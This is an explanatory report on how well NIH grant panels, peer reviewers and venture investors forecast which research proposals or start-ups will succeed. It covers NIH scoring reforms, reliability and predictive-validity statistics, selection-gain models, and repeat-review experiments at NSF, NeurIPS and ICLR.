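# How well grant panels, peer reviewers and investors identify good research ideas in advance

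## How panels and investors choose before the work is done

Grant agencies, scientific journals and venture capital firms all practice ex-ante selection, which means they pick a few candidates out of many before anyone can tell which will turn out well. A grant agency commits money to experiments that nobody has run, and a venture investor buys part of a company that may not have a customer yet. A journal editor has a finished study to read, but can't yet know whether the finding will hold up or whether anyone will build on it.

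The largest and best documented case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the biomedical research in the United States. It awarded $35.3 billion in grants in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). It received 62,592 applications for research project grants, the main type of award, and funded 8,161, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 21.3% in 2023 and 18.5% in 2024. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026), by a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, shows that the rate fell from above 30% to about 20% within a couple of years after a doubling of the agency's budget ended in 2003, and then stayed there for roughly two decades.

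### One application at the NIH

The application goes first to the Center for Scientific Review, an NIH office that assigns it to one of the agency's institutes and to a study section, the NIH's name for a review panel. Federal law requires two levels of review, according to NIH's *Peer Review Process*, and scientists from outside the government do most of the first-level review. Some institutes used to run their own first-round panels. In March 2025 the NIH announced that it would move all first-round panels into the Center. The agency defended the plan as a way to remove bias, but critics feared it would allow political influence, according to Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* (2025).

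The panel meets four to five months after the application deadline, according to the timetable that the University of Oregon (2020) gives its researchers.

Before the meeting, at least three panel members write critiques of the application. They have the applicant's research strategy, which sets out the question, the reasons for asking it and the methods. They also have short biographies of the team and a description of the laboratory and other resources. Their main task is to give an overall impact score. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* defines overall impact as the likelihood that the project will exert "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field, so the score is a forecast, although many people read it as a grade.

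Since January 2025, reviewers of most NIH research project grants have based that forecast on three factors. They score the importance of the research and its rigor and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. For the third factor, the expertise of the team and the resources available to it, they only record whether these are sufficient. The NIH dropped the scores for investigator and environment to keep general reputation from swaying the result. In its guide for reviewers, the NIH (2025) tells them to ask "Should it be done?" when scoring importance and "Can it be done well?" when scoring rigor and feasibility, and not to average the two scores. The overall score should be no better than the importance score, so a project with a 4 for importance and a 1 for rigor should get a 4 or worse.

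These preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses. Regular study sections stopped discussing or scoring the lower half in February 1995, according to NIH's *Referral & Review*. For each application that is discussed, the assigned reviewers present their views, the panel discusses it, and the assigned reviewers may change their scores. Every panel member then votes, including those who wrote no critique. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute (NIAID), each member privately marks a whole number from 1 to 9, and staff average the votes, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten. If fourteen members vote 2 and six vote 3, the average is 2.3 and the application's score is 23.

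Some panels score more harshly than others, so a score of 23 can be excellent on one panel and ordinary on another. Many applications therefore also get a percentile score. According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from the neurology institute NINDS, this ranks an application against the others that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. Lower is better, so an application at the 10th percentile is in the best tenth. Applications that go to one-off special panels generally don't get a percentile.

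The panel's critiques and scores go to the institute's program staff, who compare them with the institute's priorities and draw up a proposed list of awards. An advisory council carries out the second level of review, and the institute's director, rather than the panel, decides which grants to award.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the last step was often nearly mechanical. About half of the NIH's institutes set a payline, a cutoff in review scores or percentiles. They funded nearly every application that scored better than the cutoff and made some exceptions for those that scored worse. In November 2025 the NIH issued a policy, effective from the council meetings of January 2026, under which institutes "must not rely on" paylines (NIH 2025). They are to consider the whole review, together with their own priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of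 grants and the NIH money each investigator already has. Directors have the same authority to decide as before, but there is no longer a strong presumption that they will follow the scores.

Panels are also discussing fewer applications. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 forced the cancellation of many review meetings, and the NIH introduced shortcuts to catch up, which it has since extended because applications kept coming. It reviewed a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 councils and already had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Most panels now discuss 30–35% of their applications, down from about half. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed" and remain eligible for funding, but they receive only three critiques and no score from the full panel.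 The panel rules out the lowest third. Applicants whose work the panel did discuss learn less than they used to, because they now receive a sentence on the degree of consensus and a few bullet points instead of a written account of the discussion.

Meanwhile, money for new projects was getting scarcer. In June 2025 the NIH began putting half of its remaining funds for new research project grants into awards paid in full at the start. Paying for several years at once uses more of the current year's budget on each grant, so fewer applicants get one. Awards fell by a fifth in fiscal 2025 even though total spending on research project grants rose by 3%. The number of these grants fell again in fiscal 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges.

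NIH proposed a further change in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), published on August 14. Panels would keep voting as they do now, but nobody outside the review process would see the result. Applicants, program staff, institute leaders and councils would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". They would still get the critiques, with the assigned reviewers' scores for importance and rigor. One of NIH's reasons was the "imperfect discriminative ability" of the scores. Comments closed on October 13, and the agency had announced no decision by early December.

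With a success rate of 13%, about half of the applications in the "most competitive" quarter would go unfunded even if every award went to that group, and officials would have to choose among them without the panel's ranking. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that review would then work more as an "eligibility screen" than as the main scientific basis for decisions. It conceded that scores may not separate two neighbouring applications, but argued that they can still separate the top of a panel's list from the bottom. However, Jon Lorsch, the NIH's deputy director for outside research, said at an NIH (2026) webinar on the new strategy that the approach makes peer review more important, because officials now have to consider everything the reviewers wrote. Both sides are guessing to some extent, and the loss from hiding the scores depends on whether small differences in score predict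 later results.

The pseudonymous blogger DrugMonkey (2026), a working reviewer, thinks the new system is more or less here already. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey reports that the NIH used to fund virtually every application up to about the 9th percentile, and now does so only up to the 4th. After serving on a panel whose applications came up for funding in fiscal 2026, DrugMonkey looked up the winners and found some whose scores could not have been outstanding, though this is one person's recollection of one panel. The post is more useful on how scoring works. DrugMonkey says reviewers have long shaded their supposedly objective scores toward the outcome they want, because the score was their way of telling officials "fund this!"

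### A start-up and a manuscript

Venture capital firms choose with far less paperwork. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms and found that the average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. In the survey, about a quarter of the opportunities (roughly 50 of the 200) lead to a meeting with the company's management, a third of those (about 17) reach a meeting of the firm's partners, and roughly half of those (about 8) go on to due diligence, the detailed checking of a company's claims, people and finances.

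Much of the selection happens before the first of these steps. Only 10% of the deals in the survey began with a company's own managers approaching the firm. Over 30% came through the investors' professional networks, another 20% from other investors, and almost 30% from the firm's own searching. A founder whom nobody in the network knows may never be counted among the 200, whereas an NIH applicant can count on three readers.

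Investors also give the team more weight than grant reviewers do. The founding or management team was the most important factor for 47% of the firms, while 37% named something about the business, such as the product, the market or the business model. NIH, by contrast, now instructs its reviewers to treat the team as little more than a pass-or-fail check. Investors make only modest use of formal forecasts. Among early-stage investors, 31% don't project a company's cash flows at all, and 17% use no quantitative measure to evaluate a deal. But venture investors can adjust after the initial decision. Gompers and colleagues found that they seldom compromise on board control or on the right to invest in later rounds, and these terms let them replace a struggling founder or put more money into a company that is doing well.

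A journal editor usually rejects plainly unsuitable manuscripts and sends the rest to two or three specialists, who write reports and recommend accepting the paper, rejecting it or asking for revisions. Computer science conferences use a similar process, with numerical scores and a fixed deadline. Boudreau (2026) explains in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* why this counts as a choice made in advance. Reviewers don't normally repeat the experiment or rerun the analysis. They judge whether the result is likely to be right from the methods, the argument and the fit with existing knowledge, and its importance depends on what other scientists do with it in later years. A finished paper shows that the researchers could carry out the study, but most of the other uncertainty remains.

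### Measuring how well a selector chooses

Four terms recur in research on all of these systems.

Reliability is how closely independent reviewers or panels agree on the same proposals. It is high if two panels separately rank the same hundred applications in nearly the same order, and close to zero if their rankings look unrelated. Reviewers often disagree, and Boudreau points out that this may be because specialists notice different things in a proposal rather than because they are careless.

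Predictive validity is how strongly scores given in advance correlate with later results. A funder could test it by correlating the scores its panels gave ten years ago with the citations the funded projects have since collected. (With NIH percentiles, useful scores would produce a negative correlation, since low numbers are good.) High reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity, because reviewers who all favoured famous universities would agree closely and might still predict very little.

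The base rate is the share of successes expected from picking at random among the same candidates. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) followed more than 8,000 deals that came to one early-stage venture firm, and 30% of the start-ups later raised at least $1 million in venture funding. If 30% of an investor's picks from that pool had reached this mark, the investor would have done no better than picking at random.

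The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose 10 projects out of 100 succeed. There are 900 ways to pair a success with a failure, and if the success has the better score in 630 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure how common success is, so readers also need the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that succeed. If only one candidate in a hundred succeeds, most picks based on a score with an AUC of 0.70 will still fail.

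### What counts as a good choice

Somebody has to decide what a success is before calculating any of this, and a selector may be after three different things.

A good research idea may be one that leads to sound work, meaning a study with suitable methods whose results other people can trust, or one that leads to important results. A team can measure something trivial with great care, or pursue a major question with a design that could never answer it. The NIH's two scored factors match soundness and importance fairly closely, and the ceiling rule puts importance first. Reviewers are probably better at judging soundness, at least when the work is weak. Boudreau concludes from 52 published experiments on working review systems that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking the good ones.

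The third aim is counterfactual impact, the difference the funding made compared with what would have happened without it. A panel could choose sound and important projects every time and still achieve little if all of them would have found money elsewhere. NIH reviewers are not supposed to consider this, and under the NIH guide an investigator's funding status must not affect their evaluation. Institutes consider the question afterwards, when they look at how much NIH money an applicant already has and whether a budget reflects "actual need".

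The NIH (2026) sorts applicants for its standard project grant, the R01, and similar awards by career stage. "Established" investigators will have NIH funding next year even if their current application fails, while "at-risk" investigators have held a large grant before but will have no funding if it fails. In fiscal 2025, the established group had the highest funding rate of any, 19.6% against 16.9% for those at risk, and made up about 43% of the scientists who won new awards. Established investigators had more funding to fall back on than their competitors, but their existing grants pay for other work, so the projects they proposed might not have gone ahead without the new award.

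A venture investor can mostly ignore whether a rival firm would have backed the same company, because a stake in a successful company pays the same either way. But when a public agency funds research that someone else would have funded, it spends money that could have gone to research nobody else was willing to pay for.

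## How much accurate selection is worth

If a funder can support only a tenth of its applicants, the value of accurate forecasts depends on how much the projects differ in usefulness. Even perfect forecasts would gain almost nothing if the projects were all about equally useful, but slightly better ones can justify a lot of spending on review if one project in a hundred is worth more than the other ninety-nine together.

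### When outcomes follow a bell curve

The simplest calculation assumes that scores and outcomes both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with most projects near the average and very few far from it. The funded group then beats a random draw from the same pool by

average gain = r × i × σ

Here r is the predictive validity, the correlation between score and outcome. σ is the standard deviation of outcomes, and about two thirds of projects fall within one σ of the average. The selection intensity, i, is how far the funded group's average score lies above the pool's, in standard deviations of the score. It depends only on the share funded, and is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top 20%, 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1% (University of Washington lecture slides on breeding, 2023). The NIH's 13% success rate gives an i of about 1.63, and a venture firm that backs four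 companies out of 200 has an i of about 2.42.

Suppose a panel funds the tenth of proposals it scores highest. Their scores average 1.76 standard deviations (σ) above the mean, but scores predict outcomes only loosely, so their outcomes average only r × 1.76σ above the mean, where r is the correlation between scores and outcomes. If r is 0.2, the gain is 0.35σ, and an outcome that good beats about 64% of the pool, compared with 50% for an average one. If r is 0.1, the gain is 0.18σ. If r is 0.5, it is 0.88σ, which beats about 81% of the pool. Funding the top 20% instead lowers the gain per project to 0.14σ, 0.28σ and 0.70σ for r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

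In *A new coefficient*, the psychologist Brogden (1949) restates his earlier result that the correlation between scores and outcomes measures how efficient selection is, if the two have distributions of the same shape and are linearly related. Under those conditions, a score with a correlation of 0.2 delivers a fifth of the improvement that perfect foresight would. This is a fairer measure of the score's value than the 4% of variance in outcomes that it accounts for.

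By the same arithmetic, funded projects will on average turn out worse than their scores suggest. At r = 0.2, the funded tenth scores 1.76 standard deviations above average but turns out to be only 0.35 above. This happens because the highest of several noisy scores tends to contain a large error in the candidate's favour, as Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of selection by fallible judges.

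The formula gives the average gain, and the gain in a single small round can be higher or lower. Beaton and Barone (1981), in *The Usefulness of Selection Tests in College Admissions*, calculated how often random selection would do as well as selection by test score, and concluded that even fairly small correlations give results that chance doesn't often beat. The odds depend heavily on the number of awards. A random draw of 10 projects from 100 would match or exceed that gain of 0.35σ about one time in eight, while a draw of 100 from 1,000 would do so about one time in 10,000.

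These calculations assume that scores are equally informative along the whole range. Plant breeders use the same formula, and *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* notes that it strictly applies only to a single population with a uniform correlation. Peer review may well not meet that condition, since Boudreau found it better at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. In an extreme case, a panel would identify the worse half of proposals perfectly but be unable to tell the rest apart. Its verdicts would correlate with outcomes at about 0.80, so the formula would predict a gain of 1.40σ from selecting the top tenth. The actual gain would be only 0.80σ, because the panel would have to choose at random within the better half.

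Picking a single winner is riskier still. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines how badly choosing one option by an imperfect evaluator's scores can turn out, with no assumptions about how the outcomes are distributed. With fifteen or more options, even a correlation of 0.9 between scores and outcomes guarantees nothing about the one chosen. That is a worst case rather than a typical one, but it shows how much the simple formula depends on assuming a bell curve.

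### When a few projects hold most of the value

Research and start-ups often have heavy-tailed outcomes, meaning that a few cases account for most of the total value. In a common model, the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. This distribution arises naturally when success is the product of many factors. A project that is twice as good as another on each of five factors is then worth 32 times as much, but it would be worth only twice as much if the factors were added.

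If the panel funds a share p of proposals and the cut-off score is c, in standard deviations above the mean, the funded group's average value is

Φ(rs − c) / p

times the pool's average. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and r is now the correlation between the score and the logarithm of value. To see where the formula comes from, count each proposal in proportion to its value, so that one worth ten times as much counts ten times. This moves the average score up by rs, because the valuable proposals tend to score higher. The share of the pool's total value above the cut-off is therefore Φ(rs − c), and dividing by the share of proposals funded gives the multiple.

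Let s = 1.5, so that the best 1% of proposals hold about a fifth of the total value and the mean value is about three times the median. If the top tenth is funded, c = 1.28. With r = 0.2, rs − c = −0.98 and Φ(−0.98) = 0.163, so the funded tenth holds 16.3% of the pool's value, about 1.6 times what a random tenth would hold. With r = 0.5, it holds 3.0 times what a random tenth would.

| Correlation r | Normal outcomes: gain, top 20% | Normal outcomes: gain, top 10% | Heavy-tailed outcomes (s = 1.5): funded tenth compared with a random tenth | Share of the best 1% that the funded tenth contains |
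|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 0.18σ | 1.3 times | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.28σ | 0.35σ | 1.6 times | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.70σ | 0.88σ | 3.0 times | 52% |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.40σ | 1.76σ | 5.9 times | 100% |

At r = 0.2, a funder that chose at random would have to spend about 60% more to get the same total value, assuming the extra projects were as good as the first ones. Even at r = 0.1, it would have to spend almost 30% more. For a large agency, avoiding that extra spending would justify a fair amount of reviewing.

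The last column is less encouraging, because a weak forecast can be well worth paying for and still miss most of the best work. Out of 1,000 proposals, ten are in the best 1%. A panel with r = 0.2 that funds 100 proposals will fund about two of those ten and reject about eight. At r = 0.5, which would be very good forecasting, it will still reject about five. These numbers depend only on how the proposals rank, so they stay the same however skewed the values are, but each miss loses more value when the tail is heavier.

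*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) describes the same pattern in other fields. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Extreme cases on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome, because other factors matter too and few people are exceptional in all of them.

Brogden's interpretation of r also overstates the gain from selection here. Perfect foresight would make the funded tenth worth 5.9 times the average, a gain of 4.9. A score with r = 0.2 gains 0.6, about 13% of that rather than the 20% his interpretation implies. The choice of units can have the opposite effect and make a panel look less accurate. In this model, a score that correlates at 0.2 with the logarithm of value correlates at only about 0.1 with value itself, so an analyst who used raw citation counts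 would rate the panel about half as good as an analyst who took logarithms first would.

### How skewed research and start-up outcomes are

Research citations fit this picture reasonably well. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed up papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and took logarithms of their citation counts, which removed the heavy tail and made the distribution closer to a bell curve. The raw counts are far more uneven than reviewers' scores. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that average review scores at ICLR, another machine learning conference, were roughly normal, while some papers had thousands of citations and others had none. A reviewer cannot record on a ten-point scale that one paper may matter a thousand times as much as another.

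The blog Nintil quotes figures from a study by the economists Li and Agha of NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The median grant's papers had 116 citations, while the mean was 291 and the standard deviation 574. If citations per grant are lognormal, s is about 1.3, which makes them a little less skewed than in the worked example. The study covered only funded grants, and the spread among all applicants may be wider.

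Start-ups are much more extreme. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on performance, report that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, account for more than two thirds of the total market value, and the top 1% for more than four fifths. A lognormal distribution needs an s of about 3.2 to match these shares. Among scientists with long careers, the most cited 1% get only about 7% of all citations, according to a fitted model. That is closer to the 3.7% of output that the top 1% produce in ordinary jobs of medium complexity, such as cooking, than to the start-up figure.

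| Outcome | Share held by the best 1% | s that fits | Funded tenth compared with a random tenth, r = 0.2 | Same, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations over a long scientific career | 7% | 0.85 | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Citations to an NIH grant | about 15% | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Market value of a Y Combinator company | about 80% | 3.2 | 2.6 times | 6.2 times |

The bottom row is an average over a great many investments. At r = 0.2, a fund that backs thirty companies from its top-scored tenth has about an even chance of holding none of the best 1%, and at r = 0.5 the chance is still about one in five. A fund that holds none of them will probably do far worse than the average multiple.

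The lognormal is also partly a choice of convenience. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that lognormal distributions usually seem to fit better than power laws, which have even heavier tails, but that the data often can't settle which fits best. Citations may also exaggerate differences in the quality of the work, since researchers tend to cite papers that are already widely cited.

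Results can be heavy-tailed even when no one could have predicted the winners. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lottery, where winnings are very unequal although every ticket had the same chance. A funder can act only on its forecasts, which vary much less than results do. With s = 1.5, a project at the 99th percentile of outcomes is worth 33 times the median. But a proposal at the 99th percentile of scores has an expected value only twice that of a proposal with a median score at r = 0.2, and about six times at r = 0.5. Daniel and Todd think performance in science is partly predictable, because past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. They consider it debatable whether forecasts are also heavy-tailed in most complex work.

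### Predictive validity in drug discovery

The best-known argument that small gains in accuracy matter comes from the pharmaceutical industry. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The trend is known as Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the rule that computer chips keep getting cheaper and faster. Drug research tools improved over the same period. The number of candidate molecules each chemist could make rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster.

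Scannell and Bosley's model treats drug discovery as a search for rare successes. Each candidate has a score on some test, such as its effect on diseased mice, and a true value in patients. The two are correlated, and each follows a bell curve. A company takes forward every candidate above a cut-off score. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of those would work in patients, for different correlations and different numbers of candidates tested. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped.

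Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work, the test has r = 0.4, and the company keeps only the top-scoring one in 10,000. About 21% of those it keeps will work. If it tests ten times as many and keeps the top-scoring one in 100,000, the share rises to 28%. If it instead improves the test to r = 0.5, the share rises to 35%.

That comparison, in which greater accuracy beats a tenfold increase in numbers, applies to searches that discard nearly everything. It doesn't carry over directly to a grant panel, which is far less selective. If 1% of proposals are outstanding, as before, and r = 0.4, about 4% of those in the top-ranked tenth are outstanding. Raising r to 0.5 lifts this to about 5%. Keeping r at 0.4 but attracting ten times as many proposals of the same quality and funding the top hundredth lifts it to about 9%. The panel would therefore gain more from the larger pool, if it could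 find that many good applicants and enough reviewers.

Another of their results applies more directly to funders that review in several rounds. A single test that correlated at 0.9 with the outcome needed 14 candidates for each real success it found, while three successive tests that correlated at only 0.6 with the outcome and with one another needed 70. A second test can make the final selection worse if it largely repeats the first and correlates weakly with the outcome. An extra round of review therefore has to add new information about the project, and agreement with the first round doesn't show that it does.

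Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research slowed because its best tests were no longer needed once they had led to good drugs. A good animal model of stomach ulcers, for example, leads to good ulcer drugs, and companies then move on to diseases for which they have only poor models. This is a hypothesis, and the calculation shows only that a fall in validity could be large enough to cancel the gains in speed. The history of antibiotics gives the hypothesis some support. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers around 1930 had more success testing a few hundred compounds in live animals than companies had around 2000 screening some ten million against isolated bacterial targets.

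The follow-up paper also estimates that if all the work before human trials predicted a drug's usefulness with r = 0.7 rather than 0.5, the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials. But confidently distinguishing those two correlations would take hundreds of candidates with known results, and companies almost never learn how the candidates they dropped would have done. Scannell and colleagues count management committees and a venture firm's investment process as "decision tools" in the same sense as a laboratory test. A committee that asks for the wrong information can predict much worse than the available evidence would allow.

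## How far reviewers agree with one another

A panel can't predict results well if another panel would have scored the same proposals quite differently. Suppose the scores of two independent panels correlate at R, their reliability, and each panel's scores correlate at r, their predictive validity, with a later outcome such as citations. Averaging the scores of a very large number of such panels would cancel out their differences, and the average would correlate with the outcome at r/√R. No correlation can exceed 1, so r can't exceed √R. For example, panels with a reliability of 0.25 can have a predictive validity of at most 0.5.

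A funder can raise this ceiling by averaging more reviewers. If R₁ is the reliability of a single reviewer's score, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n reviewers:

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

With R₁ = 0.2, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 2.0/2.8 = 0.71. The ceiling on predictive validity is 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.65 for three and 0.85 for ten. Actual validity rises in the same proportion, so if the average of three reviewers correlates with outcomes at 0.2, the average of ten would correlate at about 0.26. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this raises the gain for a funder that backs the top tenth of proposals from 0.35σ to 0.45σ, but it requires more than three times as much reviewing. The formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and score independently.

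### Reviewing the same grants twice

In the best-known repeat review, published in *Science* in 1981, Cole, Cole and Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of three fields. About four new reviewers rated each proposal. Cole and his colleagues reported that the new ratings would have reversed the agency's decision in 25% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

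Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to the word "reversed". Cole and his colleagues had ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of reviewers' average ratings, and counted a proposal as reversed if it fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. Harnad pointed out that the count of reversals adds nothing to these correlations, and a calculation supports this. If two sets of ratings follow bell curves and correlate at 0.62, about 29% of proposals will land in different halves.

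For the same level of agreement, two panels' choices overlap less when money is scarce. If their scores correlated at 0.6 and each funded the top half of proposals, they would share about 70% of their winners. If each funded the top 13%, the NIH's recent success rate, they would share only about 43%, compared with 13% if both chose at random.

Smaller studies found agreement at least as weak. Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared how a committee of eleven and a pair of independent reviewers judged 32 proposals at a research institute of McGill University. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that even the proposal ranked first in that study had a 9% to 35% chance of falling below the funding line, depending on which pair of reviewers read it.

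Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, simulated a second panel using the scores that 45 Australian panels of seven to thirteen members gave to 2,705 medical research proposals in 2009. For each proposal, they drew repeatedly from its own panel's scores, sometimes using one member's score twice and leaving another's out, and checked whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line. Of the 620 funded proposals, 59% fell below the line in some of the draws.

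In the 59% figure, a funded proposal that missed in a handful of draws counts the same as one that missed in half of them, so the figure isn't a funded proposal's chance of losing. But the method probably understates the role of luck in one respect, because panel members had heard the same two colleagues present each proposal before they scored it. Graves and colleagues expected two real panels to differ more than their simulated ones did.

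The study also found that larger panels were more consistent, and that the extra reviewing was affordable. Applicants bore 85% of the total cost, mostly in time spent writing proposals, while reviewing accounted for only 9%. With panels of eleven, each additional proposal reliably placed above or below the funding line cost about A$18,500, or 3% of the average grant.

### Agreement on strong applications and on all of them

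In 2018 a team led by Elizabeth Pier asked 43 experienced reviewers to score 25 NIH applications and found no agreement among them about quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, doubted that much can be concluded from this about NIH review in general. The estimate was based on 83 scores, and its margin of error included a single-reviewer reliability of up to 0.14. All 25 projects had also eventually won NIH money, so they probably differed less in quality than an ordinary batch. However, nine of the 25 applications were first versions that the NIH had turned down, according to an earlier paper from the same project, *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017).

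Erosheva and colleagues measured agreement across the full range of applications. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, scored before any discussion, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only the best-scored applications in either set, the estimated reliability fell to about zero and stayed there until they included roughly the top 70%. Reliability drops in a select group because the proposals differ less from one another while reviewers still differ as much.

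Agreement between reviewers can appear to be zero among strong applications and still be respectable across all applications. Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to pick out the best applications and to measure agreement about them. Grouping applications with similar average scores removes much of the variation that reliability depends on, so their analysis can't show how well reviewers tell strong applications apart.

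Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) offer better evidence on that point in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They analysed scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, giving each application about 26 reviewers. The NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and the other half only after rejection and revision. With three reviewers per application, reliability was 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken twelve. That implies a low but nonzero reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

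The next table compares these figures with single-reviewer reliabilities from the NSF and the Australian Research Council, which Lee (2012) lists in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*. The other columns follow from the Spearman–Brown formula and the square-root ceiling.

| Proposals | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers | Highest possible validity with three | Source |
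|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, economics | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Lee |
| NSF, chemical dynamics | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | Lee |
| Australian Research Council, physical sciences | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Lee |
| NIH, all applications | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.78 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH, 48 projects that all won funding eventually | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Forscher and colleagues |

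The higher figure in the two NIH rows, 0.61 with three reviewers, is good enough to screen out much of the weak work from a full pool. The lower figure is the better guide for an agency that funds 13% of applications, because its hardest choices are among good ones.

Forscher and colleagues also found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count grants and publications. Reviewers agreed much less about significance, and it would take 17 to 21 of them to reach a reliability of 0.5. The NIH's 2025 rules drop the investigator score and put importance first, which gives more weight to a judgment on which reviewers have agreed poorly.

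Some funders report much better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a European Union grant scheme, found very high agreement between reviewers' independent assessments and suggested that the high standard of the proposals might be part of the reason. Similar proposals tend to get similar scores, but they also lower reliability, which depends on how much the proposals differ. Close scores therefore don't show that reviewers could have ranked these proposals consistently.

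### Two committees for the same papers

Computer scientists have run the most direct tests of agreement by sending the same papers through two complete review processes. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, two independent committees reviewed 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them (25.9%). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%). Huang (2026) collects these results in *The Review Lottery* and notes that, in both years, one committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

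In 2021 the committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, and 99 papers, about half of each list, were accepted by both. If they had accepted the same numbers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers, and each would have accepted only 23% of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed much more than chance would predict, but one committee's acceptance was still weak evidence that another would have accepted the paper.

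Measured against chance, the committees agreed equally well on acceptances and rejections, in each case about a third of the way from random to perfect agreement. Of the papers one committee rejected, 85% were also rejected by the other, but each committee rejected about 77% of all papers, so most of these would have been rejected twice even if the decisions had been random. Chance agreement also complicates a finding about grants in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for poor applications and only 33–35% for the top-scored ones. Erosheva and colleagues offer firmer evidence that reviewers distinguish among weak applications better than among strong ones, because they found some agreement within the lower-scored half of applications and none within the upper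 half.

Two studies from late 2026 examine whether review has become less consistent as submissions have multiplied. Both use public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, and their findings seem at first to conflict. Huang modelled the final scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of them, with no robust trend over the nine years. Huang also tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With the usual four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure for comparable papers was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat too low.

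Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' pre-discussion ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, a second set of reviewers would accept 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, if the conference took the top 32% each time. A paper in the top tenth had a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. Because nobody knows the papers' true quality, they are ranked by the average rating that a large number of reviewers would give.

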